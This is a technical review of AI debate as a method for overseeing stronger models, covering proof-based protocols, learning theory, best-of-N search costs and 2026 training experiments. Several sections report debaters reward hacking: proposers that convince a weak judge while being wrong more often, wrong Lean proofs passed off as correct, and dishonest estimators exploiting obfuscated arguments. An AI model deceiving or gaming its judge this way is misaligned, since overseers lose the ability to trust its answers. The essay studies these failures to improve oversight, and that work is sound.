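Suppose two thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most do. A quarter of the positive studies would have to be wrong to reverse the majority, so ρ is 4. If a claim needs all ten of its parts to be true, one error overturns it, and ρ is 10.

Without stability, a dishonest estimator could use obfuscation in reverse. Given a true claim with 1,000 subclaims, it could declare the claim false and then rate every subclaim 99.9% likely to be true. An honest prover could show that the last rating was too low, but would gain only 0.001 for doing so.

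When both conditions hold, an honest prover earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against any estimator, where d is the number of rounds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that, for every prover, there is an estimator that limits the prover's average reward to

P(the prover's answer is right) / ρ^(d+1) + η.

The estimator can make the margin η smaller by doing more computation. Lying often lowers the limit on the prover's reward, so the prover does better by being honest. If the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator then finds a nearly best reply, the prover answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly, where ε is now a chosen error level.

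To guarantee that more than 95% of answers are right, with ρ = 4 and three rounds, the provability and stability conditions can each fail on at most one question in 25,600. This guarantee applies to average accuracy across questions, so a prover could still be wrong every time on some rare type of question.

The second half of the theorem doesn't need stability, so the estimator can still prevent a prover from profiting by lying when the prover's arguments are unstable. According to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), the protocol then returns no answer, which is safe but not very useful if it happens often.

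One proposed way to make arguments stable does affect safety. It takes a majority vote over many pieces of evidence for each claim, which works only if the pieces are independent. Ten studies that share a faulty dataset would count as ten votes. The protocol doesn't check for independence, so somebody has to establish it another way.

### What the estimator has to know

The bound on the estimator's computation contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts in each split. This factor is about a billion for ten parts and more than 10^89 for 99, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that q is a small constant.

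The proof also doesn't provide a practical way to build the estimator. Its construction starts with uniform probabilities and repeatedly corrects them wherever the prover could tell them from the truth. This takes few corrections, so the finished estimator is fairly small. But each correction requires the true answers, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure "cannot be run". They show that a good estimator exists, but training would still have to find it.

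A commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes both have the same heuristics, as two copies of one model would. If the prover were a stronger or very different model, it might make arguments that the estimator couldn't defend against. Another commenter asked about human judges with a consistent bias, such as rating pleasant claims as more probable. Irving agreed that this could break the method and called it a big issue.

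### Whether this settles the problem

Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it should substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split up questions. She found the paper's title a bit misleading and didn't think the protocol solved the examples in *Debate update*. Her concern had always been how to recognise honest arguments that look like obfuscated ones. A judge can already avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but this also loses good answers. Jacob Pfau, who works with Irving, suggested that many people hadn't realised the problem was limited to losing good answers, and that the result should matter more to them.

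When another commenter asked which claims might lack a stable argument, Barnes pointed to any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest working around this by having debaters prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use the protocol for claims that rest on empirical evidence. That would help with mathematics, but a long legal contract or a large program can also fail because of one bad part.

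A later result supports Barnes's caution. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of stable problems. The proposer splits its claim into parts and says which are true. The critic can win at once by showing that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the parts. Otherwise the critic picks a part at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that part until a person checks a single statement.

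Suppose the proposer says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim and that a majority is enough. If the conclusion is false, at least 17 of those 66 papers don't support the claim. A critic who doesn't know which ones are bad can pick one of the 66 at random and will find a bad one at least a quarter of the time. Honesty is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does, and this guarantee holds for every question, not just on average.

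Over d levels, the critic exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d. The table shows how much the argument's structure matters with three levels and 99 parts per split.

| What the conclusion needs | ρ | Debates needed to expose one false claim, on average |
|---|---|---|
| A majority, with 66 of 99 parts said to be true | About 4 | At most 64 |
| A majority, with 50 of 99 parts said to be true | 50 | At most 125,000 |
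| All 99 parts | 99 | At most 970,299 |

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it learns about human judgement only from answers to questions. For the claim with 1,000 subclaims, the critic and judge together would need at least 800 answers to be right 90% of the time. Doubly-efficient debate can reduce the judge's share to one answer, but the debaters still have to work through all 1,000 subclaims. A better protocol would have to use further knowledge of how people judge or where flaws are likely to be.

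Barnes saw two reasons for hope. First, obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct for arbitrary claims or because honest debaters can usually find a compact, stable argument. She thought the debaters in her own experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. Second, a protocol might be able to detect when debaters understand an argument well enough that they would find any flaw in it. This is true of a mathematician reading a short proof but not of someone searching for the factors of a huge number. Irving agreed with her that experiments were needed and said that later studies had lacked the power to detect the problem.

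### Training models on the protocol

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models on prover–estimator debate. The questions came from QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading test whose passages are often several thousand words long. The prover and the estimator both started as Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has about a billion parameters. GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 replaced the human judge and checked the final subclaims by majority vote.

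Training ran for up to 100 iterations, with three debates per question in each. The estimator learned at every iteration from the difference between its probabilities and the checkers' verdicts. The prover learned by reinforcement learning every fifth iteration, so it had at most about 20 updates. This schedule follows the theory, which requires the estimator to adapt to the prover. The estimator's reward departs from the theory, because in the original protocol the estimator loses what the prover gains.

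Neither model clearly improved. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its errors fluctuated throughout training with only hints of early improvement. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and a measure of how far it had moved from the original model stayed almost flat. Guan and Hou note that a frozen prover would probably have behaved much the same.

Their abstract says that agents "exploit estimator weaknesses or collapse into non-informative equilibria". The results fit the second description better, and the models seem never to have learned to play the game. A prover that had learned to exploit the estimator should have earned positive rewards and moved away from its starting point. In a sample debate with a 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at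 every level even though it had the passage.

Guan and Hou argue that the failure comes from a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what reinforcement learning can teach a model, and is "not merely due to insufficient scale". As evidence, they compare the theory's assumptions with their results, in which the estimator was poorly calibrated, the splits were incoherent, the prover barely adapted and the checkers' verdicts were noisy. But the first three problems could arise because a small model is bad at reading long passages and splitting claims. Incoherent subclaims would also be hard to check, which could explain much of the noise.

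Runs with models of 3 billion and 8 billion parameters slightly support Guan and Hou's view, since the estimator's errors still fluctuated and the prover's reward stayed near zero. But 8 billion parameters is small for 2026, and the 8-billion-parameter run lasted only 120 iterations, which took four days. Guan and Hou list model scale among the likely causes and say their sample debate suggests a need for more advanced models. Larger models trained on other forms of debate in 2026 improved, although they also learned to exploit the judge. The mismatch may be real, but this experiment can't separate its effects from those of weak models, few updates and noisy rewards.

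It also didn't test the protocol's main purpose, because the debates were shallow and none contained a deliberately hidden flaw. Guan and Hou propose to start with subclaims that a program can check exactly, then train the estimator on a cleaned-up set of splits before training both models together. They would test the protocol on deep arguments with hidden flaws only once that training is stable.

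## The theory of learning in debates with too many possible arguments

The models that Guan and Hou trained never learned to play prover–estimator debate well. The theorems behind that protocol don't rule this out, because they show that good strategies exist but not how training would find them. In *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) study how many rounds of learning two debaters need to reach an equilibrium when there are too many possible arguments to list.

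### Regret and equilibrium

In Chen and colleagues' model, two players debate many times. In every round, each player chooses one of the N = 2^n possible arguments of length n, and the judge's reward depends on both choices.

Regret measures how much better a player could have done by making the same argument in every round. Suppose a player earns 55 points in 100 rounds, and the best single argument would have earned 70 against the same opposing arguments. The player's regret is 15, or 0.15 per round. A player with low regret may still lose most debates if no single argument works well against that opponent.

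In debate, one side usually gains what the other loses, so if both players have low average regret, their average play is close to an equilibrium. For example, if rewards run from 0 to 1 and each player has an average regret of 0.1, neither could gain more than 0.2 per round by changing strategy. The equilibrium can still favour a false answer if the judge is easy to mislead.

### Few rounds but too much computation

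The standard method keeps a weight for each of the N possible arguments. After each round, it raises the weights of arguments that would have done well, then picks the next argument at random with probability proportional to its weight. After T rounds, total regret is at most about √(T ln N).

With n = 1,000, N is about 10^301 but ln N is only 693. Average regret is then about √(693/T), which falls to 0.1 after 69,300 rounds, ignoring constants. That many rounds is manageable, but the player has to update 10^301 weights in each one.

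A best-response oracle removes the need for a list, because it returns the best reply to the opponent's past arguments. But Hazan and Koren (2015), in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, prove that even with an exact oracle, no method can in general guarantee an average regret below one half in fewer than about √N steps. Chen and colleagues describe this result as a regret of order √N, but the original theorem is about running time. Running time makes more sense here, since a player can't lose more than one point per round and √N is about 10^150.

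| Method | Steps to reach an average regret of 0.1 with n = 1,000, ignoring constants |
|---|---|
| A weight for every argument | About 10^306 |
| Exact oracle | At least about 10^150 |
| Noisy oracle | About 69,300 |

An opponent can exploit a player that always chooses the exact best reply. Suppose there are only two arguments, and the player always uses the one with the better record. An opponent who knows this can make that argument earn nothing in the next round while the other earns a point. The player earns almost nothing, although either argument alone would have earned about half a point per round. The player can avoid this by choosing between the two arguments at random. But when there are 10^301 arguments, it can choose at random only among those it has found, and the oracle returns just one per call.

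A noisy oracle adds a random bonus to each argument's record before picking the best, so the opponent can't predict the choice. Chen and colleagues point out that an existing method that does this brings regret back down to about √(T ln N) with one call per round. Over 69,300 rounds, the average bonus is 10 points, but the largest among the 10^301 arguments is about 6,930, or 0.1 per round. The noise that makes the choice unpredictable may therefore also put an argument first through luck.

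The main new theorem concerns a stricter measure called internal regret, which is how much better the player would have done by replacing one particular argument with another every time it came up. A noisy oracle that searches over such replacements keeps this below about √(T ln N) too, but each round takes roughly T ln(T/δ) calls to the oracle, where δ is the chance of failure. For 69,300 rounds and δ = 1%, that is about 76 billion calls in total. The constants in the proof would also raise the number of rounds about 36-fold, to 2.5 million. When one side gains exactly what the other loses, low ordinary regret is enough, so the stricter result matters mainly for games in which both sides can gain.

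### What the oracle hides

Chen and colleagues assume that every call to the oracle takes one unit of time, which leaves out the search that makes debate difficult. The oracle has to find the best of 10^301 arguments, and it needs the rulings the judge would have given on arguments that nobody made. The figure of 69,300 therefore counts rounds and doesn't measure how many human queries the method needs.

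The noisy oracle also has to give each argument its own random bonus. *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning and Auction Design* (Dudík, Haghtalab and Luo, 2016) calls this method inefficient when the number of options is exponentially large. The paper shows that a player can get the same benefit with a reasonable amount of computation if the problem has certain kinds of structure, as some auctions do. It isn't clear that human verdicts on long texts have such structure.

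A trained model can only approximate the oracle. *Online Non-Convex Learning* (Suggala and Netrapalli, 2019) analyzes the effect of this error when the player chooses numbers instead of texts. If the oracle falls short of the best total score, the paper's upper limit on average regret rises by the whole shortfall. If the model's reply is 0.01 points per round worse than the best one, the shortfall over 69,300 rounds is 693 points. Average regret can never exceed 1, so the theorem then guarantees nothing. A real model may do far better than this worst case. Suggala and Netrapalli consider it reasonable to assume an oracle because simple training methods seem to find nearly optimal neural networks quickly. The same may be true of language models in debate, but only experiments can show whether it is.

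Chen and colleagues ran a small experiment around the end of 2023. GPT-3.5 played both debaters and the judge on 100 of the easier questions from the reading test QuALITY. Only the debaters could see the passage, and after each of up to five rounds the judge gave a probability for each answer. In the control condition, the models always chose their most likely words. The researchers then added noise by letting the debaters choose words more randomly, distorting the probabilities that each debater saw, or doing both.

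Each kind of noise increased the share of correct verdicts, and combining them increased it most. If noise made no difference, a gain that large would occur by chance about one time in 22 (p = 0.045). This is weak evidence, because three versions were tested on 100 questions. The experiment also hardly tests the theorem, since it involved no training and random wording is very different from a best reply with a random bonus.

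### A small set of good arguments

Most of the 10^301 strings are gibberish, so a player might hope to ignore nearly all of them. *The Hidden Game Problem* (Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan, 2025) assumes an unknown set of r good arguments. A good argument earns at least one point whatever the opponent does, and any other argument earns less than one.

Under this assumption, every best reply belongs to the good set. The player starts with one arbitrary argument, asks the oracle for best replies, and adds them to a short list. It then uses an ordinary method with one weight per argument on the list. The theorem limits swap regret, which compares the player's results with those of any fixed rule for replacing each argument with another. After T rounds, this is of order

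√(T r³ ln r),

which doesn't depend on N. A second part of the algorithm uses the noisy oracle to keep ordinary regret low even if no good set exists.

The theorem helps only if there are very few good arguments. With seven, r³ ln r is about 667, close to the ln N of 693 in the earlier example. With 100, it is 4.6 million, and reaching an average regret of 0.1 takes about 460 million rounds. The formula is not useful for a good set as large as all grammatically correct sentences, which is one example Buzaglo and colleagues suggest.

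The published algorithm also stops adding arguments to the list after the first log T rounds, which is fewer than 20 here. An opponent could wait until then and play so that the best choice is a good argument missing from the list. The proof doesn't seem to cover this case. Letting the player keep adding arguments should fix it, because the list can't grow much beyond the good set.

The assumption itself is harder to fix. It requires a good argument to do better than every bad one, whatever the opponent argues, but in a debate the value of a reply usually depends on what it replies to. Buzaglo and colleagues list this as a limitation, and they have not yet tried the method on language models.

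### Learning how the judge decides

In the work so far, the oracle already knows how the judge would rule. Lechner and colleagues instead have the debaters learn this from verdicts. In each round, the proposer commits to a yes or no answer to a question, the debaters exchange a fixed number of arguments, and the judge applies a rule to the exchange to reach a verdict. Nobody tells the debaters the true answer. They know only that the judge's rule belongs to a given class of possible rules.

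Every rule in the class must be valid, meaning that for each question the proposer can defend exactly one answer against any replies, and that answer is the true one under the rule. A mistake is a round in which the proposer commits to a false answer.

The debaters need a restricted class to learn anything general. If the answers to different questions could be completely unrelated, the debaters would have to guess again on each new question and could make an unlimited number of mistakes. In a narrower class, a verdict on one question can also rule out answers to others.

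In an example based on one of their proofs, the debaters are asked every round whether any of 20 files contains evidence of fraud. At most one file does, and the judge says yes only on seeing it. Each debater can show one file per round, so two cooperating debaters can go through all 20 in ten rounds. If the proposer alternates between yes and no during those ten rounds, it makes five mistakes whichever answer is true. No strategy without random choices can guarantee fewer, because both answers remain possible until the tenth round.

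Five is the debate learning dimension of this class. To define it in general, Lechner and colleagues imagine a hostile environment that chooses the questions and verdicts, as long as some rule in the class fits all of them. The debaters choose their answers and arguments so as to limit the damage. The mistakes are then counted under whichever remaining rule makes the debaters' answers look worst:

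dimension = max over environments, min over the debaters' choices, max over remaining rules, of the number of mistakes.

The definition has to include past mistakes because the debaters never see the true answers. They may discover only in round ten that their answer in round one was false. Lechner and colleagues prove that the dimension equals the number of mistakes that the best cooperating debaters make in the worst case if they don't choose at random. If the dimension is infinite, no strategy without randomness can guarantee a limit on the number of mistakes.

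To follow the best strategy, the debaters have to consider every way the remaining debates could go, which nobody could compute for arguments 1,000 tokens long. Lechner and colleagues count mistakes but leave out the computation needed for the search, while Chen and colleagues count rounds but leave out the task of learning the judge's rule. A real training run has to include both the search and the learning.

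### Opposed and cooperating debaters

The definition assumes that both debaters want to find the truth. When they compete instead, the results depend on how designers measure success. Lechner and colleagues give an example with a single question and two possible arguments for the proposer. One always leads the judge to the true answer. If the proposer uses the other, the critic's reply decides the verdict. The proposer doesn't know which argument is which.

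If a designer judges critics by how many debates they lose in the worst case, a critic that always agrees with the proposer does as well as any other, because in the worst case the proposer is always right and can't be beaten. But with that critic, a proposer that starts with a false answer and the weaker argument never learns of its mistake. This happens at least a quarter of the time.

A better measure is the critic's regret, which counts only losses it could have avoided. A critic with no regret has to contradict the proposer whenever doing so could change the verdict, and the expected number of mistakes falls to at most 1.5. Lechner and colleagues also prove that total mistakes never exceed the sum of the two debaters' regrets. Ordinary reinforcement learning would probably avoid the first problem anyway, because a critic that contradicts false answers wins more often than one that always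 agrees.

In their next example, opposed debaters do badly even by this better measure. One special question has an unknown answer, and the judge rules correctly on it whatever the debaters argue. Cooperating debaters therefore make at most one mistake. The answer to each of infinitely many other questions is no, but a new coin toss decides which argument proves it each time. Over a long series of these questions, no proposer can be sure of losing fewer than half its debates on average. A proposer that always guesses at random on the special question therefore has the best possible worst-case regret. If only the special question comes up, this proposer is wrong half the time and never improves.

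Lechner and colleagues say that adversarial debaters can't learn in such cases, but the theorem proves something weaker. A proposer that copied the judge's first verdict on the special question would have the same worst-case regret and make at most one mistake. The example shows that low worst-case regret doesn't guarantee learning, but not that competition prevents learning.

They suggest that training debaters to cooperate could be a promising and underexplored approach, but it would need a different source of reward. In ordinary debate, each debater only has to try to win. Their cooperating debaters try to minimise false answers, and nobody can reward them directly for this when the true answers are unknown.

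### When the judge makes mistakes

Suppose the judge in the fraud example overlooks the evidence the first three times it appears. Debaters who know this can happen have to show each file four times before ruling it out. This takes 40 rounds instead of ten, and a proposer that alternates between yes and no makes 20 mistakes instead of five. With dimension d and k wrong verdicts of this kind, the total is d × (k + 1).

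Lechner and colleagues prove that for every d there is a class in which k wrong verdicts force on the order of d × k mistakes, even if the debaters choose at random. In ordinary online learning, the learner sees an answer after every guess. If k of those answers are wrong, the number of mistakes is at most about

k + √(kL) + L,

ignoring constants, where L is the number of mistakes that the best learner makes in the worst case when every answer is right. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 verdicts are wrong, and L and d are both five. The ordinary learner makes about 127 mistakes, and the debaters in the fraud example make 505. The ordinary learner's error rate stays close to the 1% error rate of its feedback, while the debaters' rate is about five times as high.

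The damage can't be much worse than this, because Lechner and colleagues give a strategy that makes at most 16 × k × d mistakes on average. It runs 4k copies of the best learner and gives the answer that most of them favour. One copy, picked at random, chooses the arguments and receives the verdict. Each wrong verdict misleads only that copy, so at least three quarters of the copies remain reliable. But the debaters have to know a limit on k in advance, and each copy has to do the same impractical search as before.

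The result also affects the choice of class. If the judge's real rule isn't in the class, each verdict that differs from the closest rule in the class counts as wrong. A narrower class makes d smaller but may make k larger. For example, a class of judges who always notice a missing control group is easier to learn than one that also includes careless judges. But real people are sometimes careless, and with the narrower class every lapse counts towards k.

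### From the worst case to training

These theorems rule out any proof that a few wrong verdicts will do only a little harm in every class of judges. Such a guarantee requires further assumptions about the judge or the errors. The theorems also rule out any proof that an exact best-response oracle is enough for every large game.

These worst-case results don't predict what will happen in a typical training run. In the fraud example, the judge's errors fall on the only verdicts that matter. If the judge instead overlooked the evidence at random one time in ten, showing the judge each file twice would reveal the evidence 99% of the time. The difficulty also depends on how the questions are chosen. According to Hazan and Koren, if they come at random instead of from an opponent, a learner with an exact oracle needs on the order of ln N steps instead of √N. *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy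 as Statistical Learning* (2022) extends this kind of result to questions that an opponent can influence but not choose freely.

Training questions usually come from a fixed collection, so the hostile sequences in these proofs are unlikely. But the arguments come from an opponent, and a debater rewarded for winning will look for cases where the judge makes mistakes. Wrong verdicts in debate may therefore be closer to the worst case than random errors would be. How often real judges are wrong has to be measured in experiments.

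Even random errors can stop all learning if they point in the same direction. In another example from Lechner and colleagues, every question has the same true answer, and each debater can choose between two arguments. For one of the four combinations of arguments, which varies from question to question, even a correct judge gives a verdict opposite to the true answer. Debaters who choose arguments at random and follow the majority of past verdicts make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long they continue.

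Now suppose that in a random third of rounds, the verdict goes against the truth whatever the debaters argue. Verdicts in the other rounds are right three quarters of the time, so overall they are right exactly half the time (2/3 × 3/4), and the debaters can't learn anything from them. An ordinary learner given answers that were wrong a third of the time could still find the truth by following the majority. If only a fifth of debate rounds went this way, verdicts would be right 60% of the time, and the majority would eventually settle on the truth.

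## Best-of-N search over a debate tree and what it cost

Best-of-N sampling is a rough substitute for the best-response oracle in these theorems. A model writes N replies and keeps the one that the judge scores highest. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) used it to search a whole tree of debates without training either debater. The work comes from the research group Arcadia Alignment, which wanted to test debate rules using few resources before committing to reinforcement learning.

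*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) had earlier used best-of-N with a shortcut. The judge chose a debater's most persuasive argument by reading each candidate next to a placeholder for the opponent's argument, which said only that the opponent's answer was best and the other side was wrong. An argument that beats a placeholder may still lose to a real reply. Gould and colleagues generated real replies instead of using a placeholder.

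### Working backwards from the last turn

For each question, the proposer writes 50 solutions. The critic writes 50 critiques of each solution, and the proposer writes 20 rebuttals of each critique. A weaker model then reads every finished debate and says in one word, yes or no, whether the solution is correct. The proposer's score is

P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)),

using the probabilities that the judge assigns to the two words.

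The search starts at the end of the debate. Here is a tiny tree with invented scores, in which each solution has two critiques and each critique has two rebuttals:

| Solution | Critique | Proposer's score after each rebuttal | Best rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 or 0.6 | 0.9 |
| A | 2 | 0.3 or 0.2 | 0.3 |
| B | 1 | 0.7 or 0.5 | 0.7 |
| B | 2 | 0.6 or 0.4 | 0.6 |

The proposer would always use its best rebuttal, so only the last column matters. The critic minimizes the score, so it would choose critique 2 in both cases, which leaves A with 0.3 and B with 0.6. The proposer therefore submits B, even though A has the highest single score in the table.

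Gould and colleagues use a softer version of this rule. They don't take the very best of the 50 solutions, but calculate how often each one would win if the proposer drew n of them at random, with repeats allowed, and kept the best. If r is a solution's rank, from 1 for the worst to 50 for the best, that probability is

(r/50)^n − ((r − 1)/50)^n.

With n = 10, the top solution is selected 18% of the time, and one of the ten best is selected 89% of the time. The same formula applies to critiques and rebuttals. The researchers can make either side search harder by raising n, without generating any new text. At n = 1, a player doesn't search, and all its replies count equally.

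### The bill

The full tree takes about 52,500 calls to the debating model per question. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, these calls cost about $500, or roughly one cent each. The judge was a much smaller model that wrote a single word each time, so scoring the debates cost about $3. At these prices, the 28 questions in the main experiment would cost about $14,000 with one debating model.

There were no human judges. At one minute each, scoring the 50,000 finished debates for a single question would have taken one person 21 working weeks.

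Most of the money went on the last turn, because each new turn multiplies the number of debates. Gould and colleagues call deeper debates "prohibitively expensive" but don't price them. The last two rows of this table extend their figures by simple arithmetic, with 20 replies to every text in the turn before and the same average price per call:

| Turn | New calls per question | Approximate cost |
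|---|---|---|
| Solutions | 50 | Under $1 |
| Critiques | 2,500 | $25 |
| Rebuttals | 50,000 | $475 |
| A fourth turn | 1,000,000 | $10,000 |
| A fifth turn | 20,000,000 | $200,000 |

The extra turns would probably take more compute than estimated, since the model has to read a longer debate before each reply. Gould and colleagues considered Monte Carlo tree search, which explores only the more promising branches. But the branches worth exploring depend on how much each side searches, so the researchers would have needed a new tree for every setting.

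### What happened to accuracy

The questions came from three collections with answers that a program can check. LiveCodeBench contains programming problems, miniF2F contains theorems to prove in Lean, and ARC-AGI-1 contains puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from pairs of coloured grids. The researchers picked questions that Sonnet 4.6 got right in more than 5% but at most 60% of eight attempts, which left room for improvement. The judge in the main results was Qwen3.6-35B, which had no access to the program's results.

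Gould and colleagues measured how often the proposer's final choice of solution was correct. They used this measure rather than the judge's accuracy because debate training is meant to produce better answers, and a judge that is often wrong can still favour right answers on average.

When the proposer searched for whatever the judge liked, with no critic, accuracy on the visual puzzles rose by about 20 percentage points. On the programming problems, the proposer convinced the judge more often but was right less often, which is reward hacking without any training. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, found the same pattern on a much larger set of 1,319 school maths problems. As N grew, the judge's score for the chosen answer kept rising, while accuracy peaked and then fell. A larger sample is more likely to contain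 a wrong answer that the judge badly overrates.

Adding a critic generally raised accuracy. On the programming problems and the Lean proofs, it also made the judge harder to fool, so the proposer won less often and was right more often. A rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming problems and the puzzles but lowered it on the Lean proofs. The proposer won more of the Lean debates when it could rebut, presumably by convincing the judge that wrong proofs were correct. The judge had to guess whether a proof would compile, although Lean could have checked this immediately.

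A debate also gives the judge and the proposer more text to work with than a lone answer does. To test whether length explained the gains, Gould and colleagues let the proposer think privately for as many tokens as the longest critique and rebuttal contained. This improved its solutions in all three collections. Debate still did better than the extra thinking on programming and the puzzles, but it did worse on the Lean proofs, where a developer with a fixed number of tokens would have done better to use them on the proposer's thinking.

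The broad pattern held for two other debating models and two other judges, and for 30 questions drawn at random from those that Sonnet 4.6 solved only some of the time. But the samples are very small, with only ten programming problems in the main set, and the researchers didn't test other prompts for the debaters.

Independent evidence supports using a critic more clearly than adding a rebuttal. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) ran debates on 976 programming problems and 120 harder grid puzzles. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and removing the later speeches made no measurable difference. The paper measured the judge's verdicts, not the proposer's choice of solution, which may explain some of the disagreement.

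### Does it help to pick the best critique?

The main surprise was that accuracy was about the same whether the critic used its ordinary critiques or searched for the ones most damaging to the proposer. The same was true of rebuttals. This is a concern for debate, which is supposed to work because each side looks for the strongest reply.

The experiment could easily have missed a small effect. A larger N puts more weight on fewer texts. With best-of-20, the top five of the 50 solutions receive 88% of the weight, so one lucky or unlucky solution can change the result. On the programming problems with rebuttals, a stronger critic seemed to help slightly, but the 95% confidence interval was too wide to tell whether the gain was real. The proposer was also close to a perfect score in some conditions, so a better critic had little room to help.

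Critic search raised accuracy on five of the ten programming problems, mainly by finding an input on which a wrong program fails. In one problem, the program has to calculate the average number of moves a randomly moving token takes to visit every point in a network with N arms, each M points long. The proposer had guessed a formula from the one example in the question. In a weak critique, the critic tried several small cases, found that the formula seemed to fit most of them, and still insisted that it must be wrong. The judge gave the proposer a 59% chance of being right. In a stronger critique, the critic pointed to a network with two arms of one point each, where the formula gives 6, and claimed that the true answer is 4, and the proposer's score fell to zero.

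Gould and colleagues present this as a critic successfully computing a counterexample. The formula does fail on that network, but the critic's answer is also wrong. The correct answer is 5, because the token needs one move to reach the first point, one to return, and three more on average to reach the other. The weak critique had tried the same network and got 6. Both critiques miscalculated, and the one whose wrong answer contradicted the formula won. This led the judge to the right verdict here, but the same search would also favour a confident miscalculation against a correct program.

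On another programming problem, critic search lowered accuracy. The proposer's program was wrong, but even the strongest critique contained no input that broke it. The critique's own working showed that the program handled one of the supposed failures correctly.

A commenter who followed up the results suggested that extra critiques help in a different way, by smoothing out the judge's reactions to individual critiques. When the critic doesn't search, a solution's score is the average over all its critiques. In the invented example above, solution A averages 0.5 and B averages 0.55, so the proposer would choose B even if neither side searched. The commenter found that averaging had a large effect, while choosing the harshest critique had very little effect except on programming with rebuttals. An ordinary critic may therefore be good enough, but only if the proposer can get many critiques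 of each solution.

### Why the search has to move into training

After 52,500 calls the debating model is unchanged, so the next question costs another $500, and a million questions would cost $500 million. Amortised search avoids this by training a network, but as *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) points out, that network serves only one goal, while a planner that searches afresh can take on a new one without retraining. That flexibility is useful for testing debate rules, because scoring an existing tree with a new judge costs about $3 a question, whereas a training run would have to start again. Searching afresh costs too much per question for a product.

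Training also avoids building the full tree. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, pick one turn of each debate at random. The model writes the earlier turns once, writes several versions of the chosen turn, and then finishes each debate with a single reply per remaining turn. It learns only from the scores of these versions. With 20 versions, a three-turn debate takes at most 60 calls, and a fourth turn raises this to 80 instead of adding a million calls. Each score is noisy because a single reply is a poor substitute for a search. But the replies come from the model being trained, so as it improves, they become better evidence of how a strong opponent would answer. Amplification avoids building its full tree in much the same way.

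Best-of-N is a limited guide to what such training would produce. It can make a text at most N times as likely as before, so a proof that the model finds once in a million attempts would turn up at most once in 100,000 with best-of-10. Reinforcement learning changes the model step by step and can increase the likelihood much more. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) compared the two methods, using a large reward model in place of human judgement and smaller ones as imperfect copies of it. Under both methods, the large model's score first rose and then fell as the smaller model's score increased, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. Gould and colleagues take this as a reason to trust the direction of their results more than the size, but acknowledge that the comparison is less straightforward with two players.

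They also argue that best-of-10 is a strong enough search to be informative, because it changed the proposer's win rate by more than 20 percentage points and sometimes produced reward hacking. This argument is reasonable for the effects they saw, but it applies less to effects that appear only after longer training.

One such effect is learning across questions. In training, a phrase that happens to fool the judge on one question earns a reward, so the model uses it more often, and it may then work on thousands of other questions. Best-of-N in this experiment starts afresh on each question, so it can pick such a phrase when it appears but can't make the model more likely to use it again.

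The debaters and the judge were also weaker than they would be in practice. To save money, the researchers switched off the debaters' private reasoning, so critics thought aloud. They often announced a flaw, realised it wasn't one and moved on, and by the time they found a real flaw the judge had good reason to doubt them. The judge couldn't reason either, because the method needs finely graded scores. If a reasoning judge voted five times on each debate, many solutions would tie at five out of five. In a separate test on the programming problems, the researchers let Qwen reason and averaged eight verdicts. The conclusions about critics and rebuttals held, and the only notable change was higher accuracy without a critic.

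Gould and colleagues regard success with best-of-N as necessary but not sufficient for debate training to work on a task. "Necessary" seems too strong, because choosing among the critic's samples could not help where none contained a working counterexample, but training might teach the critic to compute one. The first training runs give conflicting evidence on whether the critic needs to be trained.

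## Reinforcement learning on debates: two training experiments of 2026

Before 2026, few researchers had trained language models to debate. An Anthropic project in 2023 found no significant gain in the judge's accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first clear gain.

Researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to debate questions about short stories from the reading test QuALITY. One debater defended the right answer and the other a tempting wrong one. Both could read the story, but the judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo, saw only the passages they quoted. Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points. Training did not improve accuracy in consultancy, a baseline in which one model argues for an answer with no opponent. Trained debaters quoted nearly twice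 as much of the story as before, while trained consultants quoted less and repeated themselves.

Rebuttals contributed little, since judges were just as accurate after one round of speeches as after two. Judges seem to have benefited mainly from seeing the case for each answer. Arnesen and colleagues assigned the answers, so their experiment couldn't show whether debate teaches a model to answer correctly. Two experiments in 2026 let the proposer choose its own answer.

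### Google DeepMind's training runs

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported training a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to debate solutions to competition mathematics problems. Their baseline was reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which is RLHF with a model in place of the human judge. The proposer writes a solution, and the judge decides whether the final answer is right. The debate version adds one critique before the verdict. One network plays both roles, with different instructions for each, and it can reason privately before it writes.

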